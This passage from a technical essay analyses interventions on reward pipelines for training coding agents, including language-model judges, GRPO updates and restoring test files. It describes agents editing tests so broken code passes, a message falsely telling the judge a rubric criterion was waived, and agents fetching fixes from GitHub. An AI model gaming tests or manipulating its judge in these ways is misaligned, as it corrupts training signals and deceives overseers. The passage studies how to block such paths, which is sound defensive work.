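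If developers switch to separate calls only for the experiment, they will be studying a different scorer from the one that trains the model. An effect measured with separate calls may not hold in the joint call if the judge changes at least one verdict in most conversations when the mode changes. Developers who want path-specific answers about a pipeline need to use separate calls in the pipeline itself. Rao and Callison-Burch give another reason to prefer separate calls, the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality tends to raise the ratings of others. This approach requires more calls.

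### One model in two scorers

In DR Tulu, language-model judgments enter both the rubric score and the citation score. Even if one model makes both kinds of judgment, developers can send each scorer a different version of the report, as they could with unrelated scorers, but only if the model makes the judgments in separate calls.

To find out how a new judge model would affect the reward through the rubric alone, developers can use the new model for the rubric and keep the old one for citations. This requires access to both models. Shao and colleagues could specify which model they meant because they used a dated release of GPT-4.1 mini. Rao and Callison-Burch used undated names for their language-model judges. A vendor can put a new model behind an undated name, which would simultaneously change every scorer that uses it.

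Using two different models as scorers doesn't make their errors independent. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. So although the path through a second judge is separate in the diagram and developers can block it on its own, the same bad response may still get a high score along both paths.

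### Instructions and content in one message

A message to the judge can affect the judge's score both as information and as an instruction. Suppose the message claiming that reviewers have waived the error-handling criterion raises $J$ from 0.6 to 0.9. Developers might want to let the judge use the message as information while blocking its effect as an instruction.

If the claim is its own sentence, experimenters can delete it and send the rest, much as a nicotine-free cigarette removes the nicotine and keeps everything else. In the experiment, the sentence adds 0.09 to the reward.

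But it doesn't divide the 0.09 between the two routes. A judge could raise its score because it followed the sentence as an instruction, or because it took the sentence as evidence that real reviewers had considered the matter and found error handling unnecessary. Some sentences are both instruction and evidence, such as "The caller already handles these errors, so that criterion doesn't apply here." No edit could keep all of that sentence's information and remove all of its influence on how the judge applies the rubric. The developers distinguish evidence from instruction, but the pipeline's diagram has no separate arrows for the two that they could set independently. They could look for such a division inside the network.

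### Restoring the test files

Developers already routinely use one path-specific intervention, though they may not call it that. Before scoring, the training system replaces the agent's version of the test files with the originals. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the test files are the delicate state, and restoring them is a fixed-state intervention because $T$ is computed with the original files, whatever the agent did to them. Since the system restores the real files rather than simulating the restoration, the actual pipeline has no path from the agent through $\Theta_T$ to $T$, and ordinary GRPO needs no modification.

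This works only if the restored files don't depend on the agent's actions. A backup inside the sandbox isn't enough, because the agent could edit that too. Applying the agent's patch to a fresh repository isn't enough either if the patch includes edits to the tests. *CUA-SWE* (2026) keeps the tests apart from the files the agent can edit and checks that the tests are unaltered. Then, with no agent involved, it rebuilds the application, applies the agent's repair and runs hidden tests.

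Restoring the files for $T$ leaves another path open if the judge still reads the log from the agent's own test run. Suppose the agent's code is broken and it edits the tests so that they pass. With the judge scores from the table above for the baseline submission, the rewards are:

| Files used for $T$ | Log the judge reads | $r$ without the edit | $r$ with the edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
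| agent's | from the agent's files | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| original | from the agent's files | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| original | from the original files | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The repair in the second row cuts the gain from tampering by 85%, but under GRPO this may be no improvement. In a group of four broken rollouts where one edits its tests, that rollout has an advantage of $+1.5$ in both the first and second rows. The repair does help when another rollout in the group has solved the task, because the tampering rollout's reward of 0.28 is then far below the best reward. But on tasks the model can't yet solve, where the incentive to cheat is strongest, the small remaining path can produce the same update as the original large one.

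In the third row, the judge gets the log from the restored tests, which closes that path. The agent can still influence the judge through its message and the code change, which shows any edit to the tests. Developers presumably want the judge to see such an edit, so they shouldn't block every path that starts from it.

The verdict also depends on the environment around the test files. The original files may import a library that the agent has replaced, so the training system has to restore that environment too. Restoration can't stop the agent from getting information from outside. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* cites a report of agents that used package servers to fetch existing fixes from GitHub. Such an agent passes the original tests with working code, and blocking this route requires controlling the network during the rollout.

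A fixed state is less suitable for parts that developers want to change, such as DR Tulu's evolving rubric. Farquhar and colleagues mention an alternative, Uesato and colleagues' *decoupled approval*, in which the agent gets feedback on a different action from the one it took. They classify it as a policy baseline whose default policy is the agent's own, sampled afresh. Developers could do something similar with evolving criteria by writing each report's new criteria from the other seven reports. No report could then influence its own new criteria in that step. But the eight reports would no longer be graded on the same rubric, which would make the comparison within the group less fair.

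### Defined, runnable and informative

An intervention is *defined* if the pipeline's functions determine its result, *runnable* if developers can carry it out on the pipeline they use, and *informative* if the result describes how the pipeline treats rollouts it is likely to meet. The answers often differ:

| Feature of the pipeline | Defined? | Runnable? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scorers in a weighted sum | yes | yes, by sending each scorer its own version | yes |
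| Gate | yes, for a stated baseline | yes, if the scorers behind the gate can run | only if one also gives the interaction |
| Test log with two readers | yes, once each reader has its own log | yes, with one saved run per version | less so when the log contradicts the code |
| Random tests or sampled judgments | averages of a weighted sum, yes; single cases only with a rule for matching noise | yes, with repeated calls | yes, if the effect exceeds ordinary variation |
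| Several criteria in one call | not for what the judge reads on each criterion | no | separate calls describe a different scorer |
| One judge model in two scorers | yes, if the calls are separate | yes; changing the model for one scorer requires access to both models | yes, though mistakes may coincide |
| Instruction and content in one message | only if the text divides into separate parts | by deleting a part | shows what the part is worth, not why |
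| Restored test files | yes | yes, before every scoring | yes for $T$; the judge needs the restored log too |
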